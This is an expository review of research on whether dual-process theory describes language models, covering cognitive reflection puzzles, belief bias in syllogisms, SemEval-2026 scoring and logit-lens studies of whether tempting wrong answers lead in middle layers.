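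*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tests a related prediction. It gave models arithmetic to do while answering questions about sentences, much as psychologists give people dots to remember. With the added arithmetic, models more often denied that implausible sentences had their literal meaning, and these errors were most frequent with 30-digit arithmetic. The prediction could have failed, so this is better evidence than a list of human-like mistakes. But it doesn't show that the arithmetic occupied anything like working memory, since a long competing task could disrupt a model in other ways.

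The third mapping corresponds to the hybrid model and predicts two separable signals, one for the lure and one for the correct answer. Researchers should be able to find both signals even when the language model answers with the lure, and to steer either one without changing the other. The mapping fails if the signal for the correct answer is missing whenever the language model is wrong, or if the two signals always change together.

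Models seem to register some kinds of conflict. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), activations in the middle to late layers distinguished conflicting inputs from consistent ones well for most types of conflict. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines conflict as a state in which a model encodes two competing beliefs about equally strongly, which resembles De Neys's measure of uncertainty. When instructed to prioritise the user, models adopted an outside suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. Neither study used reasoning problems with lures. Finding two competing signals also wouldn't establish that two processes produced them, because a single process that weighs cues would have to represent those cues too.

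### What the rival accounts predict

The table compares the two versions of dual-process theory with two simpler accounts. Every column except the last applies to conflict items with a lure fixed in advance.

| Account | Order of answers | Effect of written reasoning | Sensitivity to conflict in wrong answers | Errors on no-conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-interventionist | Lure first, correct answer later if at all | Replaces lures with correct answers when checking succeeds | None until checking starts | Few |
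| Hybrid | Either first, depending on strength | Corrects some lures and defends others | Less confidence than on no-conflict items | Few |
| Single process that weighs cues | No fixed order | Favours whichever answer the text adds cues for | Less confidence than on no-conflict items | Few |
| Lack of the needed knowledge | Correct answer leads only by luck | No reliable gain | None | Many if the model guesses, few if it has a shortcut to the tempting answer |

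The hybrid and cue-weighing accounts make nearly the same predictions. One possible difference is that deliberation in De Neys's hybrid account starts only when uncertainty passes a threshold. A language model that controls the length of its own reasoning should then write much more once its uncertainty passes some level, whereas a single process would more naturally produce a gradual increase.

A new version of the bat-and-ball problem shows how to use the table. A kettle and a mug cost $64 together, and the kettle costs $50 more than the mug. The mug costs $7, and the lure is $14. In the no-conflict version the kettle simply costs $50, so $14 is correct. A third version, meant to have no lure, uses a total of $83 and a difference of $29, which makes the mug $27. Suppose that a researcher gives a model 100 rewordings of each version and gets these results, all of which are invented:

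| Measurement | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Direct answers to conflict items | $14 in 60, $7 in 30, something else in 10 |
| Answer ahead in the middle layers, for the 30 correct items | $14 in 24, $7 in 6 |
| The 60 lure answers after written reasoning | $7 in 45, still $14 in 15 |
| Average probability of "$14" when the model chose it | 72% on conflict items, 93% on no-conflict items |
| Errors on no-conflict items | 3 |
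| Errors on lure-free items | 15 |

Lack of knowledge cannot be the main explanation, because the model solved 85 of the lure-free items and corrected most of its lure answers. The order of answers and the corrections both fit the default-interventionist account. The drop in confidence from 93% to 72% is harder to interpret, because the interpretation depends on what deliberation means in a language model. If it means written reasoning, the strict version of the account cannot explain the drop, since the model had not yet written anything. If it means processing in late layers, a partial override could have lowered the probability of "$14". A researcher who chooses the definition after seeing the results can therefore make the account fit.

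The hybrid and cue-weighing accounts fit all of these numbers. They would also fit if "$14" had led in only 3 of the 30 correct items, which would refute the default-interventionist model under the layer mapping. Testing either account would require measuring the strength of each answer or cue beforehand, as it does with people.

Even 24 out of 30 would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the lure is also a step towards the correct answer. Subtracting $50 from $64 gives $14, and halving that gives $7. Researchers could test which role "$14" plays by removing its signal from the middle layers. "$7" should become more likely if "$14" is a rival answer, and less likely if it is a step in the calculation. The lily-pad puzzle is a better choice because its lure, 24 days, is not a step towards the correct answer, 47.

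Equations can make the predictions more exact. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) represents System 2 as a rational decision-maker and System 1 by Luce's choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is its attractiveness divided by the total attractiveness of all the options:

p(a) = w(a) / Σ w(b)

It shows that a model combining the two predicts different choices than existing models do. For language models, though, a good fit to Luce's rule would not be evidence of Type 1 processing, because they normally turn their scores into token probabilities with a formula of this form, whatever computation produced the scores.

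### Controls for a fair test

A fair test of any of these accounts needs several controls:

- Every conflict item needs a matched no-conflict item. Lin describes a test of whether models recognise social blunders, in which LLaMA2-70B outperformed people because it nearly always attributed ignorance to the characters. It failed to adjust when new scenarios implied that a character knew the facts.
- Researchers should count lures separately from other errors. In the kettle example, the 10 answers that were neither $7 nor $14 say nothing about temptation.
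- The lure and the correct answer should be about equally common in ordinary text. Otherwise a model might prefer one simply because it is the more familiar string. If exact matching is impossible, the lure can be the more common answer in half of the items and the rarer one in the rest.
- The wording and numbers should be new, because models have probably seen the published puzzles with their answers. A model that has memorised "5 cents" could look reflective on the original puzzle and then give the same answer to the no-conflict version, where it is wrong.
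- Each item should appear in several formats. Lin reports that trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces, can shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times doesn't solve this, and is not equivalent to testing 1,000 people.

### How literally to take the analogy

Both Gorelik and Yang et al. use dual-process theory as an explanation. Yang et al. hypothesise that models first retrieve an answer and then adjust it, as people are thought to do. Their best evidence is the consistent gain in mathematics and physics. But the models' direct and reasoned answers come from separate runs, so Yang et al. assume this sequence rather than observe it. They acknowledge that their method is simplified and may not capture the underlying mechanisms.

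A more modest position is that models and people behave alike under similar conditions, whatever happens inside them. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) calls the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic". The researchers ran 3,600 shopping agents, built on six models, with reasoning either off or set high. More reasoning made the agents less susceptible to preselected products but more susceptible to social influence. The theory helped the researchers look for this pattern, which a general claim that reasoning reduces bias would not have predicted. But the first effect came mostly from the larger models and the second mostly from the smaller ones, so the average may not describe any single model well.

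Other writers keep the contrast between fast and slow thinking but drop the second process. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues that people deliberate by chaining automatic steps through working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, someone might retrieve 10 × 24 automatically and hold the result while working out the rest. A chain of thought has a similar structure, with forward passes as the steps and the written text as the memory. Similarly, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports both biased and consistent reasoning in a single network, without a separate symbolic system for the consistent kind.

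Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and base their account of human thinking on language models. In their theory, "10 cents" is a short, probable continuation of the bat-and-ball problem, and "5 cents" comes at the end of a longer one. People feel conflict when several incompatible continuations are probable, and deliberation is a learned habit for settling on one. The counterpart of this conflict in a language model can be measured as the spread of probability over possible next steps. But Leibo and colleagues say their theory captures the difference between fast and slow thinking "by construction", so that difference cannot test the theory. And because they based their account of people on language models, a resemblance between the two is weaker evidence than if the account had been developed independently.

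Lin is the most sceptical about inferring a process from an answer, and uses the term "mechanistic substitution" for cases in which a model produces a human-like response by a different process. A model could answer "10 cents" because the phrase is common in similar text, without anything like a default answer that a later step could check. Lin proposes instead defining computational analogues, which keep a psychological concept's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. An analogue of override could be an event in which a lure that researchers specified in advance is at first the model's leading answer, then later computation suppresses it and the correct answer replaces it. Researchers could look for this event in the model's layers or in its written reasoning, and they might not find it.

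## Do models make the errors these tests were built to elicit?

Some models have made these errors more often than people do. The largest GPT-3 models gave the intuitive wrong answer on most items of the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), and models from several companies have judged the validity of syllogisms partly by whether the conclusion was believable. The best recent models rarely make either error on short problems. Telling what kind of process produced an answer, right or wrong, from the answer alone is much harder than telling whether a model makes these errors.

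### The Cognitive Reflection Test from GPT-1 to GPT-4

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) is the fullest early comparison. It used 150 new puzzles, 50 modelled on each of Frederick's three, because the originals were probably in the models' training data. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, and the lure is 40 cents. In another, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. It half-fills the cave after 59 days, and the lure is 30 days.

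Hagendorff and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They also gave one puzzle of each kind to 500 people, and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. They counted answers that matched the lure separately from other errors.

The smallest models mostly made other errors, such as answering "a lot". Lures made up less than 5% of the answers from models up to GPT-3-babbage, 21% from the larger GPT-3-curie, and 70% to 90% from the davinci family, the largest GPT-3 models. With ChatGPT the lures largely disappeared:

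| Who answered | Correct | Lure | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The rise in lured answers was a kind of progress, because a model has to make some sense of a problem before it can give the lured answer. The smaller models' correct answers were little evidence of understanding. GPT-3-babbage and GPT-3-curie each got 15% right, but nearly all of these were on problems with the machines-and-widgets pattern, where repeating the most frequent number in the question gives the right answer.

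Unlike the older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked. To test whether this mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompts for GPT-3-davinci-003, and told the two newer models to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation.

Both results partly fit the mapping in which direct answers are Type 1 and written reasoning is Type 2. Prompting GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra cut its lure answers by 51 percentage points, but correct answers rose by only 23 points, while other errors rose by 28. When GPT-4 was forbidden to explain its answers, it gave lure answers again, and these made up most of its errors, but it still solved 88% of the puzzles without writing any steps. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly when it stopped explaining.

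### Worked examples and familiar puzzles

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute correct answers without written steps to "well-developed intuition". They tried to create this intuition in GPT-3-davinci-003 by putting solved puzzles of the same kind in the prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on the machine puzzles from 2% to 92%, and seven raised it on the doubling puzzles from 12% to 92%. On the bat-and-ball puzzles, it took about 30 examples to raise accuracy from 0% to 78%.

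People can acquire correct intuitions through practice too, but these examples also allowed shortcuts. The answer to a machine puzzle is always the duration given in the question, and the answer to a doubling puzzle is always the total minus one. Many of the bat-and-ball items also share numbers with one another. Three of the first 20 have a total of $12 and a difference of $10, so a prompt with 30 solved examples could easily have contained the answer to the new question in a problem about different objects.

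No-conflict items would have exposed such shortcuts. If the bat colony grew by the same number of bats each day, starting from none, it would fill half the cave in half the time. A model that had only learned to subtract one day would get this easier problem wrong.

Changing the objects and numbers in the bat-and-ball puzzle stops a model from reciting "5 cents", but the model can still reuse a method it saw many times in training. Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training probably included enough CRT-like problems for it to answer them directly, though they couldn't check because OpenAI had published little about the training. A high score on these puzzles is therefore weak evidence of reflection in a recent model, even if the wording is new. Familiarity with the puzzles could also encourage errors, since texts that explain the bat-and-ball puzzle include the wrong answer, "10 cents",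 as well as the right one.

Semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption, are less vulnerable to this problem because they have no common solution. An example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" The lure is "two", but Noah took the animals, not Moses. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 new semantic illusions, including one about which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The lure is "Antoni Gaudí", but the church is in Barcelona.

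When a model gave the lure, the researchers asked it separately where the church was, and reclassified the answer as an ordinary error if it didn't know. GPT-3-davinci-003 still gave the lure on 72% of the questions, compared with 64% for people. Without writing out their reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% correctly and GPT-4 88%. Telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its accuracy from 18% to 54%, but this instruction also revealed what kind of trick to look for.

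### Does a lure have to be a System 1 response?

Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that a person can give the lure answer through careless intuition or faulty deliberation. But they argue that models of that time had no internal short-term memory in which to test alternatives, so their lure answers "can only stem from a System-1-like process".

This conclusion follows from the models' architecture alone, whatever errors they make. By the same argument, the correct answers GPT-4 gives without written steps must also come from a System 1 process. The label therefore can't explain why one model answers "40 cents" and another "20 cents". The argument also depends on there being no way for anything like a sequence of steps to take place within a forward pass, but Prystawski and Goodman trained small networks that worked through a chain of inferences across their layers.

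Models can still give lure answers after writing out their reasoning. When told to use algebra, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote out steps for every puzzle, but 29% of its answers were lures. "Faulty deliberation" describes those answers as well as it would describe the same answers from a person.

A simpler explanation for the short answers is that the model could subtract but couldn't reliably solve the equation. Hagendorff and colleagues reply that similar models could do basic mathematics, that some lures require arithmetic, and that worked examples helped. These points show that the model could calculate, but subtracting $1 from $1.40 is easier than solving for an unknown. Hagendorff and colleagues did not test equation problems without a lure, such as Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem. The semantic illusions are better evidence that models can give a lure despite having the knowledge to avoid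 it.

### Belief bias in models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five models on new syllogisms. In one example, the premises are that all students read and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The argument is invalid, because the readers who write essays might not be students. People often accept it anyway, but they are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Like people, all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. The main cause, as in people, was a tendency to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models, even among problems with the same combination of validity and believability.

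The resemblance was weaker in Wason's selection task. Realistic rules, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, helped both people and models. But models made the usual human error of choosing the cards that the rule mentions less often than people did. They more often chose a card that the rule doesn't apply to, such as a soft drink when the rule is about alcohol. This comparison depended somewhat on how Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers.

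They also compared models' confidence with human response times, measuring confidence as the gap in probability between a model's top two answers. On syllogisms and simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, models were less confident on problems that people took longer to answer. The link remained after they accounted for accuracy and type of problem, though it was barely statistically significant for syllogisms. They found no such link in the selection task, where people who took longer were more accurate.

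The correlation between people's long response times and the models' low confidence suggests that some problems are difficult for both, which a single process that weighs cues would also predict. The long response times may reflect deliberation in people, but the low confidence is not good evidence of something similar in the models, because they did not get extra time for the harder problems.

### How much bias is left?

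*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 more recent models on 160 syllogisms. Accuracy was on average 10.8 percentage points higher when belief and logic agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and only 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. Two models were more accurate when belief and logic conflicted, by 7.9 and 13.7 points. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps, and four models scored at least 99% with gaps below 2 points.

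The larger gaps may have little to do with belief. Half of the syllogisms used invented words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted the conclusions of these syllogisms as unbelievable. A valid argument about blargs was therefore a conflict item, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. Based on the totals they report, 64 of the 82 items without a conflict were invalid, and 58 of the 78 conflict items were valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points with no influence from belief.

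Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. Accepting arguments at those rates regardless of content would still have given it a gap of about 43 points. The reversed gaps have a similar explanation. Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the valid arguments and over half of the invalid ones, and those rates alone would produce a reversed gap of about 25 points. The actual reversed gap was 13.7 points, so this model may have a belief bias that the measure hides. This is the response bias that Dube, Rotello and Heit described in people.

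The latest scores come from SemEval-2026 Task 11, a competition to build systems that judge syllogisms by their form alone. The organisers encouraged entries that could help explain the mechanisms behind reasoning biases, but ranked them only on their answers. Several teams got every item right and so showed no content effect. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues came first in two of the four subtasks with networks they had trained on rule-generated syllogisms (*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026).

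In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash replace the nouns in each argument with letters, then looked up the argument's form in a table of valid forms. Their system was perfect on the English validity subtask. A lookup table doesn't suppress any intuitions, so the absence of belief bias is not evidence that a system has overridden one.

When Gemini 3 Flash judged the English arguments directly, it was 98.4% accurate, with a content effect of 2.13. Whether that is a real bias depends on the metric. The competition divided the problems into four groups by validity and plausibility, and averaged the absolute differences in accuracy between groups to get the content effect. It then ranked systems by:

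score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, showed that this score is unstable. Even a system with no bias will make slightly more errors in one group than another by chance, and absolute differences can't cancel out. For a system with accuracy a (as a fraction) and N problems in each group, the expected content effect is roughly:

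200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The English test had 191 problems, or about 48 in each group. With groups this small, an unbiased system with 98% accuracy should show a content effect of about 2.3 by chance, which cuts its score to less than half that of a perfect system. Gemini 3 Flash's content effect of 2.13 is about what chance would produce. Only four submissions to this subtask had a content effect significantly different from an unbiased system's.

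On the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce, an entry with one error (99.48% accuracy) scored 57.68, while an entry with four errors (97.91% accuracy) scored 95.81 because its errors were evenly spread across the groups.

Smaller open-weight models did worse. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested three of them with four prompts each on a sample of 200 problems. Accuracies ranged from 79.5% to 89.0% and content effects from 3.49 to 13.71. But by the formula of Kartáč and colleagues, an unbiased system with 85% accuracy would average a content effect of about 5.7 on a sample that size, so much of the range in content effects could be noise.

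Accuracy in each of the four groups is more informative than one combined score. Akinfaderin and Diallo report it for majority votes among five combinations of model and prompt, tested on 960 problems. The table compares these votes with the people in the third experiment by Evans and colleagues:

| Accuracy | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
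|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 53% | 33% | 94% |
| Majority vote of models | 96% | 96% | 90% | 92% |

The problems were different, and some prompts included worked examples, one of which warned about believable conclusions. Even so, the human pattern has almost disappeared. Believability did not affect the models' accuracy on valid arguments and changed it by less than two percentage points on invalid ones.

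Some of the remaining "errors" may not be errors. Muhamad and colleagues give an example with the premises "no bikes are cars" and "all bikes are vehicles" and the conclusion "some vehicles are bikes". Gemini 3 Flash classified the argument as valid, which they attribute to the plausible conclusion. But the conclusion follows from the second premise as long as bikes exist, which the competition assumed. Kartáč and colleagues found a similar argument about birds and animals that was logically valid but labeled "invalid" because it didn't have the standard form of a syllogism.

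### Inferring a process from the pattern of errors

Different reasoning processes can produce the same accuracy, but which wrong answers a model gives might help narrow them down. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, took this approach with four sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They used premises about unrelated groups, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that prior beliefs could not affect the answers. They told the models to think step by step and compared their conclusions with those of 139 people. On the 27 pairs of premises that allow a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about three-quarters of the time.

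People and models made some very similar errors. When told that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. Only 3% give the correct conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. The models also did very badly on this problem, and the larger ones were somewhat more prone to such confident mistakes. Problems can therefore lead both people and models to a wrong answer that prior beliefs don't favor.

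Eisape and colleagues then compared the models with mReasoner, a program that simulates human reasoning about syllogisms. It builds a small set of individuals who fit the premises and draws a conclusion from them. For example, given that some artists are bakers and some bakers are chemists, the program might build one person who is all three and conclude that some artists are chemists. One setting, which represents System 2, controls how often it then searches for a counterexample. Here it could replace that person with two, an artist who bakes but is not a chemist and a chemist who bakes but is not an artist. The conclusion then fails, and the program outputs that nothing follows.

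Eisape and colleagues ran the program with hundreds of combinations of settings to see which versions each PaLM 2 model most resembled. The larger models resembled versions that looked for counterexamples more often. This pattern remained when they removed all the correct answers and compared only the errors, so the larger models' greater accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

That is a better argument than inferring deliberation from correct answers, and the result could have been different. But it assumes that the models use the same heuristics as people, as Eisape and colleagues recognise. This is doubtful because a search for counterexamples should often end with the answer "nothing follows", and the models almost never gave that answer, even for the 37 pairs of premises where it was correct. All the models also wrote out steps, so the study doesn't show whether direct answers look less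 deliberative.

A model's direct answers can change a great deal during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two OLMo 3 models at different points in their training. They made 200 variants of each CRT puzzle, asked for only a number, and compared the probabilities of the lure and the correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly gave the lure a higher probability on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad puzzles throughout training. The 32-billion-parameter model came to give the correct answer a higher probability, then switched back to the lure, and kept alternating.

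Its performance on ordinary benchmarks was stable over the same period, and a single further training step hardly changed its preferences, so random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation. Wen and colleagues suggest that general solutions and shallow patterns compete for the network's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which dominates. This resembles the hybrid model, in which two answers differ in strength, but a single process with changing weights would behave the same way.

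They describe the switches as movement between System 1 and System 2 thinking, even though the model wrote no reasoning in either case. Hagendorff and colleagues had interpreted GPT-4's correct answers without written steps as System 1 intuition. The two studies apply opposite labels to the same kind of answer, and collecting more such answers would not show which label is right.

Answers can still rule out some explanations. GPT-3-davinci-003 could supply the facts behind the semantic illusions it missed, so ignorance does not explain those errors. It also gave the same wrong answer as people to most CRT puzzles, which random guessing would not produce. But a final answer of "5 cents" does not show whether "10 cents" was ahead at an earlier layer or never came up. The default-interventionist model predicts that "10 cents" was ahead, and testing that prediction requires measurements from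 inside the network.

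## Does the tempting answer come first inside the network?

On some questions in some models, the tempting answer leads in the middle layers before the correct one overtakes it. The pattern is much less clear on syllogisms, which are closer to the problems that psychologists developed dual-process theory to explain. Even where the tempting answer leads early, word frequency may be a better explanation than anything like intuition.

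### How to read an answer from each layer

Most of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To produce a token, a model normalises the vector that leaves its last layer and multiplies it by a matrix W, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with hₖ, the vector that leaves an earlier layer k:

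pₖ = softmax(W × norm(hₖ))

At the last layer, this is the model's actual output. At an earlier layer, it is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing to the residual stream.

To see which of two answers is ahead at layer k, researchers subtract their log probabilities:

d(k) = log pₖ(correct answer) − log pₖ(lure)

The correct answer is more probable than the lure when d is positive. When d is −2, the lure is about 7.4 times as probable as the correct answer. If an answer has several tokens, the comparison uses only the first.

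Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, reduce the path of d through the layers to two numbers. Change of mind measures how far the lure was ahead at its strongest, minus any lead it still has at the end. If m is the lowest value of d at any layer and L is the last layer:

change of mind = min(0, d(L)) − m if m is below 0, and 0 otherwise

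Time to decision is the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end. If the model never settles on the correct answer, the time is L. (The printed formula takes the latest such layer, which would always be the last one, but the description in words makes the intention clear.)

Here are three invented models with five layers each:

| Model | d(1) | d(2) | d(3) | d(4) | d(5) | Change of mind | Time to decision |
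|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

Model A behaves as the default-interventionist model predicts. Model B never ranks the correct answer above the lure, but it still scores positive on change of mind because the lure's lead shrinks. Time to decision has a similar weakness because it counts wrong answers as the slowest possible decisions. A set of difficult items will therefore have a later average even if the model settles on its correct answers just as early.

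### Where the lure leads and where it doesn't

*Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass* (Hu and Franke, 2024), a workshop study, tried the logit lens on cognitive reflection problems preceded by statements meant to trigger deeper or shallower reasoning, such as ones about personality or physical state. Early layers seemed to favour the intuitive answer even when the final answer was correct. The study also found signs that the statements could shift a model's answer.

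Dual-process theory predicts that the tempting answer comes first, but the researchers called the evidence for this order suggestive. In bat-and-ball problems, the tempting answer could also appear early simply because it is a step in the arithmetic.

The later study by Hu and colleagues used simpler questions and many more models. They tested 18 language models from six families, with 124 million to 405 billion parameters. Some items had a competitor, meaning a wrong answer that people should find tempting, and others had a wrong answer with little appeal:

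| Domain | Item with a competitor | Item without a competitor | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | France: Paris, not Marseilles | 42 and 20 |
| Animals | Whale: mammal, not fish | Salmon: fish, not mammal | 6 and 13 |
| Gender | A carpenter who is a grandmother: woman, not man | A carpenter who is a grandfather: man, not woman | 40 and 40 |
| Syllogisms | Belief and logic conflict | Belief and logic agree, or the words are nonsense | 48 and 144 |

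They ran the capitals twice, once with an open question and once with both cities named in the prompt.

Both measures were generally higher on items with a competitor, except for change of mind on the gender items and the syllogisms, which Hu and colleagues describe as the reasoning-based domains. Time to decision was still generally higher for items with a competitor in those domains, but possibly just because the models got more of them wrong.

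Three models differed on the open capital questions. GPT-2, the smallest, favoured the lure throughout. OLMo-2 13B favoured the lure in the middle layers and the correct answer later. Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the correct answer throughout. Only OLMo-2 13B looks like a reasoner who overrides a default. Llama-3.1 405B looks more like the people in two-response studies who are right the first time, and its result counts against a general rule that the lure comes first.

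Across domains, mid-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores. But their scores were higher even on items without a competitor, so competitors can't explain all of the difference between sizes.

### Is the early answer just a common word?

Hu and colleagues chose the most populous city as the lure for every capital with a competitor. Chicago is much larger than Springfield, the capital of Illinois, and its name is probably more common in a model's training data. If early layers favour common words, Chicago would lead Springfield for a reason that has little to do with the question. In the French example, the same tendency would favour the correct answer, Paris.

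Early layers seem to favour common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave four models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and tracked their next-token predictions across layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, but only about a third of the time at the last. Later layers replaced almost 80% of those early guesses. Gupta and colleagues explain that an early layer has gathered little information from the context, so its best guess is a word that is common everywhere.

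Replacing an early guess is therefore ordinary behaviour for a language model. It happens even in passages with no lure and no reasoning problem, so it is not in itself evidence of an override.

But the result doesn't transfer directly to the capitals. Gupta and colleagues used a different tool, the tuned lens, and looked at the top prediction from the whole vocabulary instead of comparing two names. When they tried the logit lens, common tokens were a minority of the top predictions in early layers, which they attribute to the logit lens failing to decode those layers properly. Word frequency is therefore a plausible explanation for Chicago's early lead, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

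The exceptions in the study by Hu and colleagues somewhat support the frequency explanation. Every gender item has the same two possible answers, "man" and "woman", and every syllogism is "valid" or "invalid". Each profession also appears both with and without a competitor, with the correct answer switched. A general tendency to favour one word therefore can't easily create a difference between the two conditions in these domains. It could for capitals, and perhaps for animals, since "fish" is probably a more common word than "mammal". Change of mind was higher with a competitor only in the domains where word frequency could have produced the difference. Those domains differ in other ways too, including how much reasoning they require, so this evidence is only suggestive.

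A simple control would be to measure d after a prompt that mentions a city but doesn't ask for a capital. Suppose d at some layer is −2.0 after "The capital of Illinois is" and −1.8 after "My favourite city is". Chicago would then have nearly all of its lead even when the prompt doesn't ask for a capital, and only the remaining −0.2 could be evidence that Chicago is a tempting answer to the question.

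Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem because the answers are letters. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applied the logit lens to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 questions from each of four datasets. In most cases, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected by chance, then jumped at a particular layer. For a Qwen model on commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and ended at 86%.

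With four options, a wrong one would lead 75% of the time by chance. If the models had started with tempting wrong answers and corrected them later, wrong options should have led more often than that in the earlier layers, putting accuracy below 25%. Instead, the early layers seem not to have favored any option. These questions had no designated lures, so conflict items might show a different pattern. Even so, a wrong answer in an early layer may only mean that no answer is available yet. Similarly, in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the target word had a probability near zero until about layer 21 of 28, regardless of the model's eventual output.

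Some models do favour a default answer in their middle layers, but unlike a psychological lure, it doesn't depend on what makes a particular question tempting. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B first ranked the available options highest among its predictions, then switched among them. On exam questions, it had some bias towards option A in the middle layers. When classifying the sentiment of a text, it favoured "positive" on average until the last layer.

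### Can the lens misread a layer?

The logit lens assumes that a vector in the middle of the network has the same format as one at the end. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is often wrong. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did, a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size differed by only 0.0068 bits.

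Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before decoding it:

tuned lens(hₖ) = logit lens(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

Training adjusts the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ so that the prediction from layer k matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This can make predictions from the middle layers much more accurate. In a twelve-layer model tested in *Darkness Visible* (2026), the logit lens picked the right next token 10.8% of the time at layer 6 and the tuned lens did so 19.0% of the time, though the two were equally accurate by the last layer.

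The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion about the layer at which a model's answer is settled. Belrose and colleagues measured prediction depth, the layer after which a model's top answer stops changing, which is very similar to decision time. They expected questions learned later in training to need more layers. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation between prediction depth and how late a question was learned was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

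Aware of this problem, Hu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the tuned lens, for the models that had one available, and got similar results. But the comparison they report is of how well the layers predict human behaviour. It does not directly test whether Chicago is still ahead of Springfield in the middle layers with a better lens.

The tuned lens could also mislead, because it is trained to match the model's final output and might pick up a clue to the answer that the model has not yet used. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing features from one layer of a Pythia model. Features with more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a correlation of 0.89, so this concern probably doesn't rule out using the lens.

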